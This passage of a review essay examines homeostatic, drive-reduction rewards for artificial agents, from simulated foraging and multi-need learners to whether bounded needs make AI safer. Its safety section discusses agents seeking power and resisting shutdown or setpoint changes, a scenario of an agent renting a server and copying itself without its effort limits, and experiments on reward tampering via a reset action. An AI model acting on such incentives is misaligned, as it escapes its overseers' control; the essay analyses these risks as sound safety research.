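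In another world, the food was in boxes. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's life, and the best reward function rewarded opening them. Agents with this reward learned to open boxes before there was anything inside, so they could eat as soon as food appeared. Early in life, their behavior would have looked much like that of Harlow's monkeys with their puzzles.

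These results show that a reward unconnected to a present need can improve survival, but not that such a reward has to be open-ended or general. A reward for opening boxes is a specific drive of the kind Byrnes has in mind, and the search could only find the best of the reward functions the researchers included.

In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) derive a general, open-ended drive for control from the bounded need to survive. Their agent has a body that deteriorates unless the agent maintains it, and it cannot leave some states, such as death. A dead agent's actions make no difference to what happens next, so its empowerment is zero. They reason that an agent trying to maintain its body for as long as possible in an unpredictable world should seek as much control over the future as it can.

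The argument is weakest where it moves from survival to maximum control. Death reduces empowerment to zero, but an animal with few options can still live a long time. Simon's organism survives with a store of energy and modest eyesight, and a person in a dark room with a reliable supply of food and water might outlive an explorer. Seeking options can also be dangerous. The argument works best where threats are varied and hard to foresee, because the animal can't know which options it will need. Christov-Moore and colleagues also acknowledge the risk that an artificial agent motivated to persist might resist being shut down.

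Moreno-Bote and colleagues reverse the order. In their account, the animal aims for a wide variety of future actions and states, and thirst warns it that it is approaching a state in which it can no longer do anything. Both accounts predict that, in a dangerous world, an agent will go straight to food when its energy is low and move around more freely when it isn't. They differ for an animal whose needs are certain to be met for life. Such an animal would have no further use for control on the first account, but would go on exploring on the second. But a real animal can't be certain, and evolution may have given it an urge to explore that doesn't depend on working out whether its needs will be met.

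### Goals as setpoints

Human goals can also behave like needs. *Where does value come from?* (Juechems and Summerfield, 2019) proposes that people form setpoints for things such as financial security, professional status and moral worth. The drive-reduction formula then applies to these goals too. For example, a student who decides to become a lawyer can study for the exams she needs to get into law school without comparing every possible future, and each step that brings her closer to her goal is rewarding.

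In one of their experiments, people ran a virtual zoo with lions and elephants and earned money according to whichever animal they had fewer of. With two lions and six elephants, a player earned 2, so another lion was worth more than another elephant. Players considered both the size of each offer and the current imbalance. Activity in one region at the front of the brain tracked how far each choice corrected the imbalance, regardless of the total number of animals. Juechems and Summerfield call this preliminary evidence, because both animals ultimately stood for money. The rules also made balance profitable, so the experiment can't show that people seek balance without being paid to.

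Money is a difficult case for the theory, since rich people often want more of it. Juechems and Summerfield cite a study of New York taxi drivers who seemed to stop for the day once they had earned a certain amount, even when business was good. That would be a setpoint for daily income, but the finding is disputed. The economist Henry Farber later analysed far more trips and found that drivers generally worked longer when they could earn more.

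Juechems and Summerfield accept that some behaviour, such as eating dessert when full, comes from liking alone. They also admit that they don't know where abstract setpoints come from. The setpoint for body water is innate, but a goal such as becoming a lawyer is not. If reward is progress towards a goal, it is circular to say that people choose goals for their reward. They suggest that bodily needs may lead to simple goals and those to more complex ones, and that people also pick up goals from friends and advertising. An open-ended reward could also avoid the circularity. A student might choose law because it promises more to learn, or more options later, than the alternatives, and then treat the degree as a setpoint until she has it.

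## Artificial agents trained on simulated needs

In animals, hunger and thirst always act alongside other rewards, such as sweetness and novelty, so it is hard to tell how much an animal has learned from its bodily needs. The designer of a simulation can remove the other rewards and see what an agent learns from its needs alone.

### Two early systems

The commercial computer game *Creatures*, which Stephen Grand, Dave Cliff and Anil Malhotra described in a 1997 paper, used a learning mechanism close to Hull's theory. Each creature had a brain of about 1,000 artificial neurons and a simulated body chemistry that kept track of drives such as hunger, tiredness and loneliness. An event that lowered a drive released a rewarding chemical, which changed the creature's brain so that it was more likely to repeat what it had just done. An event that raised a drive released a punishing chemical. Players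 could also train their creatures by tickling or slapping them, so learning did not depend only on the drives. Because the game was not a controlled experiment, it provides little evidence of how much the creatures would have learned without their drives.

George Konidaris and Andrew Barto designed a motivational system for robots in 2006. According to *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021), the system measured each drive from 0 (complete dissatisfaction) to 1 (satiation) and applied a constant penalty for every move on which the robot did not consume the relevant resource. The reward was a weighted sum of the drives. The weights changed over time to favour resources that were hard to reach, which gave the robot more incentive to attend to needs that would take a long time to meet.

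Later researchers mostly dropped these weights. With a drive-reduction reward, an agent can learn on its own to seek a distant resource early, because a long walk while thirsty adds to its total discounted drive.

### Learning to walk, forage and build shelters

Naoto Yoshida has built many of the agents that combine such rewards with deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. In an early example, Yoshida (2018) derived a single reward from the aim of surviving. The agents learned to eat food, avoid poison and keep their internal levels stable, including when they had to rely on images.

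In 2021, Yoshida and colleagues gave an agent direct control of its simulated body. According to *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, the agent sensed its surroundings, the state of its body parts and its internal levels, and its reward combined drive reduction with a penalty for movement. It received no reward for walking itself, but it learned to move because it could not otherwise reach food. Yoshida and colleagues describe whole-body movement as a side effect of controlling internal states.

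An agent rewarded only for capturing food did not keep its internal levels steady. Both this agent and the one rewarded for drive reduction had a reason to learn to walk and find food, but the drive-reduction reward also taught its agent when to stop eating. Satiation might therefore add little if a designer only wants an agent that finds food well, but it would help a lot if the agent must also keep its internal levels steady.

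*Emergence of integrated behaviors through direct optimization for homeostasis* (Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to larger problems, including regulating temperature as well as food. In both test environments, the trained agents changed their behaviour according to their internal state. Of the reward definitions compared, the difference in drive again gave the best results.

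They also trained an agent that saw its world through a camera-like image. Its neural network came to respond most to the parts of the image that mattered for the agent's survival. The reward depended only on the state of the agent's body, yet it shaped how the agent processed what it saw. This is good evidence that a need can teach more than a few simple actions, since telling food from background in an image takes a great deal of learning.

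*Crafter*, a two-dimensional survival game used to test learning agents, requires a wider range of skills. The player's food, water and energy run down over time, and enemies attack. *Unexpected Capability of Homeostasis for Open-ended Learning* reports that an agent rewarded for keeping its body in balance learned to forage, collect water, fight and build shelters. Fighting and building don't feed the agent, but they protect the body that the reward depends on, so they can gain value from a need, just as a lever gains value from the food pellets it delivers.

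The game's designer made survival depend on these skills, just as other designers made games in which a curious player does well. *Crafter* also counts finding a diamond as an achievement, but a diamond does nothing for the player's body. An agent trained only on its needs therefore has no reason to look for one, though an agent rewarded for novelty might.

An agent can also use its internal levels to work out what has changed around it. Yoshida (2025) describes an agent that keeps a single energy level steady by choosing among food sources that change over time. Because the reward is the change in drive, an agent that can sense its energy and remember recent readings has enough information to work out which source is currently rewarding. Yoshida suggests that a network with a memory could therefore learn to adapt to changes without further training.

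### Bodies that run down continuously

In Keramati and Gutkin's original model, the body changes only when the agent acts, so an agent that reaches its setpoint can stop acting and stay there forever. Laurencon and colleagues corrected this by modeling time as continuous rather than as separate steps, and by letting the internal levels drift even while the agent does nothing.

Their 2021 agent lived in a closed two-dimensional space with four resources at fixed places. It sensed its position, the direction it was facing, the gap between each internal level and its setpoint, and any resource that was near and in view. It could turn, walk, run, eat and sleep. Walking caused muscle fatigue, which at one threshold stopped it from running and at a higher one stopped it from walking. If it went too long without rest, it could only sleep.

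The agent learned using two neural networks. One predicted how the agent's body and position would change after each action. The other estimated J, the total discounted drive expected from the agent's current state. At most steps the agent chose the action that these networks predicted would lead to the least drive, and otherwise it acted at random. The designers gave it the formula for the drive, but it had to learn how its body worked.

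After training, Laurencon and colleagues mapped J across the space for an agent that lacked just one resource. J was lowest near that resource, and the low point moved when they changed which resource the agent lacked. Since the resources never moved, the agent had evidently learned where each one was and which need it met.

The 2024 version had two resources, with setpoints of 1 and 2, and the agent started with very little of either. At first it explored and found nothing, and its levels fell below zero, which would have killed an animal. After about 3,000 steps, neither level fell below 1 again. By 8,000 steps the second level was approaching its setpoint, and by 14,000 the agent was walking directly back and forth between the two resources, although about 30% of its actions over its life were exploratory.

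These results show that the method works, but not how well, because *CTCS-HRRL* reports no run with a different reward or learner. The agent also had a ready-made action for going to a resource, so it did not have to discover every movement needed to get there. The agent's drive is the straight-line distance from the setpoints. This distance is V-shaped when only one need is unmet, so reward declines gradually during a meal only if the agent has another unmet need.

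### One learner or one for each need

All these agents add their needs into a single drive and learn from one reward. Alternatively, each need can have its own learner and reward, with all the learners jointly influencing the choice of action. Millidge and colleagues' reward bases also keep a separate value for each need, but re-weight those values as the needs change.

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) compared the two designs in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*. Their agents lived on a grid with a different resource concentrated near each of four corners. They could see the amounts of all four resources on the nine squares around them and sense their four internal levels. Each level started at 0.5, had a setpoint of 5 and fell by 0.004 per step, so a full agent that stopped eating would take 1,250 steps to reach zero. Over its single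 life of 30,000 steps, an agent used up 120 units of each resource, or 24 times the setpoint.

One design had a single neural network, which learned from the reduction in the combined drive. The other had four smaller networks, one for each need. All four received the same information as the single network, but each learned only from the reduction in its own drive. The agent added up the four networks' values for each possible action and took the action with the highest total. Each design had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters in total.

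A learner usually needs some random actions at the start, or it may settle for the first thing that works. Dulberg and colleagues reduced the share of random actions from 100% to 1% over a period that they varied from 1 step to 10,000. The agent with a single learner did better when this period was longer. The agent with four learners did at least as well as the best single-learner agents even when the period was only one step.

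They hypothesize that the separate learners explore for each other. While the food learner directs the agent to food, the water learner learns what is in that corner. This would explain the results, though a single learner with four needs also visits all four corners once it has learned where they are.

The second experiment tested how the agents adapted to a sudden change. From halfway through each life, the researchers held one of the four levels at 20, far above anything the agent had experienced. The single learner's control of the other three needs got worse and did not clearly recover. The agent with four learners controlled them almost as well as before. It had also reached stable levels sooner, while the single learner overshot its setpoints at first.

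Some of this difference may come from the reward formula instead of the number of learners. The combined drive was the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of the gaps. When one gap is stuck at 15, that need contributes 50,625 to the sum and swamps everything else. Suppose the agent then reduces another deficit from 2 to 1, with the remaining needs met. The single learner gets

√(50,625 + 16) − √(50,625 + 1) = 0.03

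whereas the separate learner for that need gets 2² − 1² = 3, as it did before the change. The single learner's reward for eating has fallen by a factor of 90. Had the designers simply added up the squares of the gaps, the single learner would also have received 3. A fair test of separate learners would have to include that version.

In another respect the comparison favoured the single learner, because Dulberg and colleagues gave both designs the discount factor that suited it best. That factor was 0.5, at which a reward ten steps away keeps only about a thousandth of its value. These agents managed without the high discount factor that the optimist's case seemed to require, probably because their world offered few distractions. If nothing nearby is worth more, even a tiny value is enough to determine which way an agent goes.

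*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), a longer study by the same group, found that agents with separate learners again explored without being made to, coped better when their environment changed, and kept their levels steady as the number of needs grew. The study attributes the last two advantages partly to this exploration and partly to more efficient learning, since each network has to represent only what matters for one need. It suggests this may be why people have long described themselves as having several selves.

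### Switching between needs

An agent with several needs can fail by switching between them too often. Suppose food and water are ten steps apart. Each need grows by 0.1 units per step, so the two together grow by 0.2. Each bite or sip takes one step and restores one unit. An agent that takes one bite, walks to the water, takes one sip and walks back restores one unit every 11 steps, or 0.09 per step, so its deficits grow until it dies. With three bites or sips per visit, it restores three units every 13 steps, or 0.23 per step, which is enough to meet both needs.

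The squared drive encourages early switching between food and water, because reducing the larger deficit always earns the larger reward. At deficits of 6 for food and 8 for water, a bite is worth 11 and a sip 15. Discounting delays the switch when the water is far away. With a discount factor of 0.9, a sip worth 15 that is ten steps away is worth only 5.2 now. An agent that compares the next bite with the next sip will therefore keep eating until its food deficit falls to about 3.

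Adding up the values of separate learners can bring the problem back. For example, an agent might stand at a junction with three paths, each ten steps long, leading to food, water and warmth. Each resource is worth 1 to the agent, and the discount factor is 0.9. Each learner estimates a position's value as if the agent will go straight to that learner's resource.

| Position | Food | Water | Warmth | Total |
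|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | 0.349 | 0.349 | 0.349 | 1.046 |
| One step towards food | 0.387 | 0.314 | 0.314 | 1.015 |
| Two steps towards food | 0.430 | 0.282 | 0.282 | 0.995 |

By this total, an agent that has taken one step towards food does better to turn round than to go on. It will hover around the junction while all three needs grow, until a random action carries it far enough down one path or one need becomes about 1.6 times as pressing as the others. The total of 1.046 is too high, because the agent can't walk down three paths at once. A single learner would not make this mistake once its estimates were accurate, because they would reflect what the agent does next. On Dulberg and colleagues' open grid, each step towards one corner also leads towards another, which makes such a trap less likely.

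Dulberg and colleagues acknowledge that separate drives create a coordination problem, and suggest training another learner to decide how much weight each need gets. A simpler remedy is to penalize movement. *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025) describes agents that minimize the sum of their unmet needs and this penalty. When resources were sparse, the agents planned ahead, for example by stocking up. In the two-dimensional worlds, however, the researchers found these policies by simulated evolution, so the agents did not learn them from their own hunger.

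### Linking one agent's needs to another's

Brown capuchin monkeys separated by a mesh will share food when only one can reach it. Yoshida and Man (2025) simulated a similar situation in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* to find out when an agent that seeks only to meet its needs will help another.

In the simplest version, two agents each have an energy level that is either high or low. At each step, a high level has a one-in-ten chance of dropping to low, where it stays until the agent eats. One agent, the possessor, can either eat or pass food to its partner, which can do nothing for itself. The simulation restarts if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row. The possessor is a neural network with a memory, and its drive is 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when it is low.

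Yoshida and Man compared four possessors. The first had only its own drive and could sense only its own energy. The second could also sense its partner's energy, which they call cognitive empathy. The third could not sense its partner's energy, but half of its partner's drive was added to its own, which they call affective empathy. The fourth had both kinds of empathy.

| Possessor | Senses its partner's energy | Shares its partner's drive | Result |
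|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | No | Rarely passes food |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | No improvement |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes | Passes food often, whether or not its partner needs it |
| Both | Yes | Yes | Passes food mainly when its partner is low |

Only the possessors that shared their partner's drive kept both agents alive for long. The others let their partner starve, even though this ended the simulation. They lost little when it ended, because their own needs were usually met.

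Sharing the drive was enough because it let a possessor with high energy gain by feeding a hungry partner. Suppose the possessor's energy is high and its partner's is low. Passing food reduces the partner's drive by 2.94, and the possessor's share of that is 1.47. Forgoing the meal gives the possessor a one-in-ten chance of becoming hungry, an average loss of 0.29, so it gains 1.18 by helping. Counting only the next step, it would gain from helping as long as its share of its partner's drive was more than a tenth. If both are low, the possessor gains 2.94 by eating and 1.47 by passing the food, so it feeds itself first. Animals may behave similarly, since Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin's review cites evidence that a shortage of energy makes them less helpful.

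In this world, eating is always best for the agent that has the food, so it is not surprising that an agent with no stake in its partner doesn't help it. The result from Yoshida and Man's third environment is more informative, because there a selfish agent could benefit from keeping a potential rescuer alive. Both agents can move around, find food and feed each other. An agent's energy falls by 0.001 per step, and a meal adds 0.1. At each step, each agent also has a one-in-2,000 chance of an accident that leaves it unable to move until its partner feeds it. Yet helping again appeared only when the agents' drives were linked. Accidents may have been too rare for the agents to learn the value of a healthy partner.

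An animal cannot read another's hunger directly, so Yoshida and Man also tried a more realistic version. The same rule turned each agent's internal state into an outward expression, a set of five numbers. The possessor learned to work out its own internal state from its own expression, then applied what it had learned to its partner's expression. As it got better at this, it learned to help. The method depends on the two agents being alike. An agent whose body worked differently could misread its partner and respond to a need the partner didn't have.

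### Needs alongside a task

Engineers usually want a robot to do a job, not just keep itself going, so recent work on robotics tends to add internal needs to a task reward. Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, reviews such designs and gives a general formula:

r = r(task) − λc

Here c is a penalty that rises as variables such as battery charge or motor temperature leave their preferred range, and λ sets how much that penalty matters compared with the task. Candia-Rivera suggests that subtracting the penalty may prevent success at the task from making up for a failing body, but subtraction alone can't guarantee this. If λ is 1 and the penalty for a dangerously hot motor is 4, an action that overheats the motor still gives the robot a net gain when it earns more than 4 from the task. To rule this out, the task reward has to be limited, or the penalty has to grow without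 limit as the danger approaches.

Internal state can also affect how an agent chooses. In Candia-Rivera's framework, a low battery could make a robot more cautious, sticking to actions it knows, or more adventurous, searching for a new charging point. The better response depends on whether the robot already knows where to charge. AlphaGalileo's *A Life-Inspired Framework for More Autonomous and Adaptive AI* describes a related proposal, in which a robot's internal condition would adjust how quickly it learns. Robots already monitor their batteries and mechanical wear, but usually only to trigger a fixed response.

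Shan, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation*, apply a version of this to simulated vehicles that search for a hidden target without satellite navigation. As the battery drains or time runs short, a growing penalty pushes a vehicle towards more efficient routes. Van Swieten and Bogacz multiply the reward by the need, but Shan and colleagues add a penalty with an upper limit to keep prediction errors stable. The vehicles also learn which radio signals predict good or bad outcomes, and combine habits with planning.

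These vehicles learned faster and more safely than vehicles using standard learning methods. But they differed in several ways, and Shan and colleagues attribute the safer exploration to learning from radio signals, so it is unclear how much the battery signal contributed. *Biomimetic self-regulation in intrinsically motivated robots* reports a more direct comparison. Its agent, modelled on desert lizards, balanced temperature, energy, water, safety and mating more efficiently and stably than an agent that could not sense its internal state. This supports giving robots the ability to sense their internal state, but not necessarily training them on the relief of needs.

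### The scale reached so far

Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin report that homeostatic rewards have also worked on a physical robot. But all these systems are tiny by current standards. The agents of Dulberg and colleagues have about a million parameters, while the largest openly released language models have a trillion or more. Developers train such models first to predict text, then on human ratings and on tasks whose answers a program can check. No leading developer is known to have trained a large model mainly on simulated needs.

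An agent trained on simulated needs learns only the skills that help it meet those needs in its world, so a larger network alone would not change what it can learn from them. The agent in *Crafter* learned to build shelters because enemies attacked it. An agent could learn mathematics from hunger only if mathematics led to food in its world, as it does for an accountant.

David Silver, who led the development of the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton come closest to proposing hunger as a reward for powerful AI. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they argue that agents should learn less from people's judgements of their answers and more from "grounded" rewards, which measure what happens in the world. They list hunger as a possible measure, along with many others such as profit, exam results and energy consumption, but don't explain how a hunger reward would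 work or mention satiation. In one of their examples, a user asks for help getting fitter, and the agent's reward depends on the user's heart rate, sleep and number of steps. A hunger reward could work the same way, with the agent learning from relieving a person's hunger rather than its own simulated hunger.

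## Whether bounded needs make an artificial agent safer

Some researchers would give artificial agents bounded needs even if those needs taught them little, because they think such agents would be safer. They worry about agents that maximise an open-ended reward. Such an agent has a reason to gain power and resist shutdown almost whatever its goal is, because more resources nearly always help it get more reward and being switched off ends the supply. The standard example is an agent that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. An agent that needs only 100 paperclips seems much less dangerous.

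Roland Pihlakas makes this case in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, and Beren Millidge makes a related one in *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*. Together they rely on four premises:

- An agent that has met its needs has no reason to take extreme action.
- When an agent has several needs, each one limits how far it will go to meet the others.
- An agent with nothing left to do is easy to interrupt.
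- Hunger and thirst change what an animal wants, which shows that goals can be adjusted from outside.

### Making success more certain

In Pihlakas's example, an agent that has to make 100 paperclips makes them and then stops. It might still harm someone by accident, but it is unlikely to harm a whole nation. Millidge agrees that bounded goals weaken the incentive to seek power, provided the goal is fairly easy to reach and the range of acceptable outcomes is broad.

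Millidge's conditions matter because a setpoint objective has a maximum but no minimum. With the squared drive, an agent five units short of its setpoint has a drive of 25, and one 100 units short has a drive of 10,000. If ordinary methods can't close a gap that large, the agent has much to gain from extreme ones.

An agent that has met its need can still gain by doing more, because it can't be certain that the need will stay met. Suppose that having exactly 100 paperclips in a bin tomorrow is worth 1, any other number is worth 0, and the agent thinks there is a 99% chance that the 100 already in the bin will still be there. A lock that raises the chance to 99.9% is worth 0.009, and a wall that then raises it to 99.99% is worth another 0.0009. An agent that maximises expected value and has nothing else to do would build both and keep adding safeguards.

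However, these gains shrink quickly and can't exceed 0.01 in total. If the effort penalty for each action is greater than that, the agent will do nothing further. An agent that earned 1 for every paperclip would carry on as long as the penalty for making one was less than 1. The bound is therefore useful because it allows a small effort penalty to stop the agent.

### Mild agents that build strong ones

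In the comments on Pihlakas's post, Steven Byrnes describes a way around this penalty. He imagines an AI that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and finds every thought and action slightly unpleasant. Building a fortress around the bin would be too much work, but the AI can rent a server, copy its own code, and delete the part of the copy that makes it lazy. The copy then works tirelessly to make success more certain. In the example above, if setting up the copy takes effort worth 0.001 and the copy raises the chance of success from 99% to nearly 100%, the lazy agent gains about 0.009. Byrnes compares this to a person who can't concentrate well enough to hold down a desk job and takes a stimulant.

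Stuart Armstrong had made a similar argument about satisficers in a 2011 post, *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. If nobody penalises an agent for being a maximiser, a maximiser can expect to do at least as well as a satisficer at the same goal. A satisficer can therefore reach its threshold by turning itself into a maximiser. If it can rewrite its own code, this may be easier than devising and carrying out a complicated plan.

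Armstrong's argument shows that a satisficer would find building a stronger agent acceptable, but not that it would choose to build one. The camper with an aspiration level of 95% could fill two canisters or hand the camp over to a tireless machine, and would do whichever came to mind first. The ordinary plan will probably come first when the task is easy, but when it is hard, building a stronger agent may be the first plan that works, and then satisficing offers no protection.

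Pihlakas accepts that Byrnes's scenario is plausible, and considers bounded needs necessary for safety but not sufficient. However, Pihlakas disputes that making the copy has almost no downside for the first agent. Pihlakas argues that the first agent is responsible for what the copy does, so any harm to the first agent's other needs should count against making it. A wall is also only a means to an end and has diminishing returns, so at some point the agent should put its effort elsewhere. Whoever ordered 100 paperclips also probably plans to take them away, so the agent has no reason to keep the number in the bin at 100 forever.

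The reply about the order improves the goal but doesn't remove the difficulty, because an agent can also make a delivery more certain. The reply about responsibility is stronger but depends on how the designer writes the objective. Byrnes's agent is penalised for its own effort but not for the copy's. If the penalty also covered work done by anything the agent creates, the agent couldn't avoid it by making a copy. The designer would then need a rule that recognises such work in every form, including work done by programs the agent starts and people it hires.

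Another reader of the post thinks bounded needs suit agents of roughly human ability and speed that can't make many copies of themselves. This limits the claim to agents that can't easily use Byrnes's escape route.

### Several needs as checks on one another

Pihlakas argues that an agent with many needs will keep returning to whichever it has neglected, because squared penalties make it spread its effort. These needs can include avoiding harm to its operators, disturbing its surroundings as little as possible and preserving people's options. Pihlakas would limit caution too, since an agent might otherwise spend all its resources checking that it had never caused any harm.

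Pihlakas has used objectives of this kind for about 15 years in software that plans work schedules. That is good evidence that they can balance competing demands. But this software chooses only among schedules, so it can't show how an agent with a wide range of actions would behave.

Byrnes objects that an agent can avoid the competition between its needs by delegating. For example, it can eat while a helper builds a fortress. Bounded needs also give an agent no reason to protect anything those needs don't cover. An agent that needs only paperclips, electricity and a tidy workshop loses nothing by draining a neighbour's well.

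A need that the agent can't meet causes the opposite problem. Suppose an agent is 20 units short on one need and two units short on each of five others. Reducing the large shortfall by one unit lowers its square by 400 − 361 = 39, while reducing a small one by a unit lowers its square by only 4 − 1 = 3. The agent will therefore work on the first need even if each unit takes twelve times as much effort. If progress is possible but very slow, it may neglect the other five for a long time. Pihlakas acknowledges this and says that an agent must sometimes give up on a need. The agent then needs a rule for choosing which needs to abandon, and a badly written rule might lead it to abandon the one that protects people.

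### Interrupting an agent that has enough

Pihlakas argues that an agent at rest has little reason to stop people from giving it a new task. If it expects its setpoints to change, it also has little reason to plan far ahead. It could still offer honest counterarguments, which Pihlakas regards as reasonable resistance.

But needs return, and an agent that plans ahead may have a reason to avoid being switched off before they do, depending on the reward formula. Suppose a saturating objective gives an agent a reward of 1 for each day it has enough, and the discount factor is 0.99 per day. If the agent expects to have enough every day, it would lose future rewards with a total discounted value of 99 if it were switched off tonight.

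With the drive-reduction reward, a fully sated agent loses nothing by being switched off, because every later reward would only make up for an earlier loss. Its future rewards are therefore worth at most 0 in total. It may even gain by switching itself off after each meal, which would make it less useful for work. A hungry agent with a drive of 36 and six bites in front of it would lose about 31 by being switched off, so it is better to interrupt it after it has eaten.

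Changing an agent's setpoint raises a similar problem. When operators raise the setpoint, the agent's drive jumps. If that jump counts as a loss, the agent has a reason to prevent the change. If it doesn't count, the agent can earn extra reward by reaching the new setpoint, so it has a reason to provoke such changes. Pihlakas says an agent should neither prevent nor provoke them, but leaves the details to be worked out and tested.

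### Goals with levers

Millidge's more original argument is that hunger changes what an animal wants many times a day without making its behaviour incoherent. Fairly simple circuits in the hypothalamus can steer a large and powerful learning system in this way. Millidge concludes that some learning algorithms must let an outside system adjust an agent's goals. Designers could use this control to correct a mistaken reward function, or to stop an agent from acting when it is very unsure what its reward function is.

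The reward bases described earlier are one attempt to build them. Millidge later found that Emo Todorov and others had developed a more general theory between 2007 and 2012. They showed, for a restricted class of problems, how to combine the best policies for two rewards into the best policy for a mixture of those rewards. Millidge thinks that large neural networks may behave approximately this way, but calls the evidence speculative.

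A reader objected that mixing policies can go badly wrong. A driver with reasons to turn left and reasons to turn right should not average the two and drive straight on. Another reader replied that the brain is thought to select one plan and suppress its close competitors. A lever would then need to change which plan is selected, instead of blending the movements.

Safety depends more on whether the agent would tamper with the mechanisms that control its needs. Millidge admits that people sometimes fight their own needs. People with bulimia, for instance, satisfy some of their hunger by eating, but then vomit and absorb few calories. Millidge also suspects that many people would remove the mechanisms that make pleasure fade if they could.

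Most animals accept changes in their needs partly because they cannot prevent them. A software agent that could edit its own code might be able to. Hunger therefore shows that a learner can keep working well while something else changes its goals, but it is weaker evidence that a learner would allow those changes if it could prevent them.

### An action that resets the needs

The arguments so far are about what an agent has reason to do, but Metoyer tested what agents learn to do when they can satisfy their needs without doing their task. Satisfying needs this way is reward tampering, which means changing the reward channel or its input instead of doing what the designer meant to reward. Tampering with a drive-reduction reward should have limited appeal, because the total reward can't exceed the starting drive.

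The agents worked in two puzzles from MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid worlds. In both, the agent has to pick up a key and unlock a door. It then has to reach a goal within 640 steps in DoorKey, or pick up a ball within 270 steps in KeyCorridor. The agent sees only a seven-by-seven area in front of it. Solving a puzzle earns a reward of 1 − 0.9t/T, where t is the number of steps taken and T is the limit.

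Each agent also had three needs, to explore, to grasp and to open, which ranged from 0 to 1 and grew a little at every step. Seeing a view for the first time in an attempt relieved the need to explore, picking up an object in DoorKey relieved the need to grasp, and changing a door's state relieved the need to open. The agent learned from the task reward plus the reduction in its drive.

MiniGrid has a seventh action, "done", which normally does nothing in these puzzles. In some runs, Metoyer made it reset all three needs to zero. Using it at the start of an attempt gives a reward of 0.75, equal to the whole starting drive.

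Metoyer trained the agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), one of the most widely used learning methods. PPO makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected. Many versions also normalise the differences between actual and expected results, rescaling them to a standard size within each batch of experience. Metoyer trained agents with and without normalisation, with 20 runs in each setting.

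| Puzzle | Growth of each need per step | Normalisation | Solved with the reset | Solved without the reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | On | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | On | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | On | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Across the four DoorKey settings, 2 of 80 runs learned to solve the puzzle with the reset action, against 71 of 80 without it.

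### Why solving still paid more

An agent that never reaches the goal gets no task reward, so its total can't exceed 0.75, however often it resets its needs. An agent that resets its needs once and then solves the puzzle gets both rewards. In a typical DoorKey layout, the shortest solution takes 17 steps. With a reset first, the agent reaches the goal at step 18 and gets a task reward of 0.97, discounted to 0.82 at the start with γ at 0.99. Adding the 0.75 from the reset and subtracting a little for needs that grow back on the way gives a total of about 1.56 at the slower growth rate.

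Metoyer checked this on 200 layouts of each puzzle. In the settings with a reset action, the best solution found for each layout was worth at least 1.46. Each of these solutions used the reset once or twice and still solved the puzzle. The trained agents earned only 0.69 to 0.72 on the DoorKey layouts. The objective strongly rewarded solving the puzzle, but the agents failed to learn how.

The agents' choices stayed close to random, so it would also be misleading to say that they had learned to tamper. A random agent uses each of the seven actions about 14% of the time. The trained DoorKey agents used the reset 6% to 10% of the time when their needs grew slowly, and 19% to 27% when those needs grew quickly. They picked up the key in most attempts but opened the door in only about one in six.

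Metoyer suggests an explanation but did not test it. An agent acting at random in DoorKey presses the reset about 91 times in 640 steps. At the slower growth rate, each need grows by only about 0.04 between presses, so the agent collects nearly all the available relief without learning anything. The reset also gives its reward immediately, while a random agent rarely reaches the goal. The frequent small rewards may therefore affect learning more than the occasional large one.

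Some of the training records fit this explanation. Of the 80 runs, 79 reached the goal at least once, usually early in training, and 77 of those still ended in failure. But only seven of the 77 had partly learned the task before getting worse. The others seem to have reached the goal by chance and never learned from it.

A similar failure may occur in agents based on language models. Metoyer, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) found that reinforcement learning fixed such agents on strategies that gave high rewards locally before they had discovered safer ones. In one of their tasks, however, the exploit also scored higher on the reward being optimised, so the objective was part of the problem.

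Metoyer's agents were useless but not dangerous, since they didn't gather resources or resist being switched off. Their failure therefore doesn't contradict Pihlakas's claim that bounded needs discourage extreme action. The failure is more worrying for a design that uses needs as safeguards. If an agent had a need to avoid harming people and could reset that need itself, it might lose the behaviour the need was supposed to teach.

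### What a charge for resetting does

In DoorKey, with normalisation and no reset action, agents that had only the task reward solved the task in 11 of 20 runs, while agents whose simulated needs grew by 1/160 per step solved it in all 20. When agents with needs could satisfy them simply by taking a reset action, they solved the task in only one of 20 runs, fewer than agents without needs.

Metoyer then charged the agents for each use of the reset.

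| Charge per reset | Runs that solved DoorKey | Typical resets per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 39 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 27 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0 |

A penalty of 0.1 per reset was enough for the agents to learn the task again in every run, although they learned more slowly than agents with no reset action. With this penalty, pressing the reset 91 times subtracts 9.1 from the reward, over twelve times the most that the needs can ever add. A random agent therefore no longer does well, and it can learn from the penalty.

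The penalty was easy to apply because Metoyer knew which action reset the needs. A designer who knows this could often remove the action instead. The penalty is more useful when the action also has legitimate uses, or when the designer can detect tampering but can't prevent it.

### Farming and exploration

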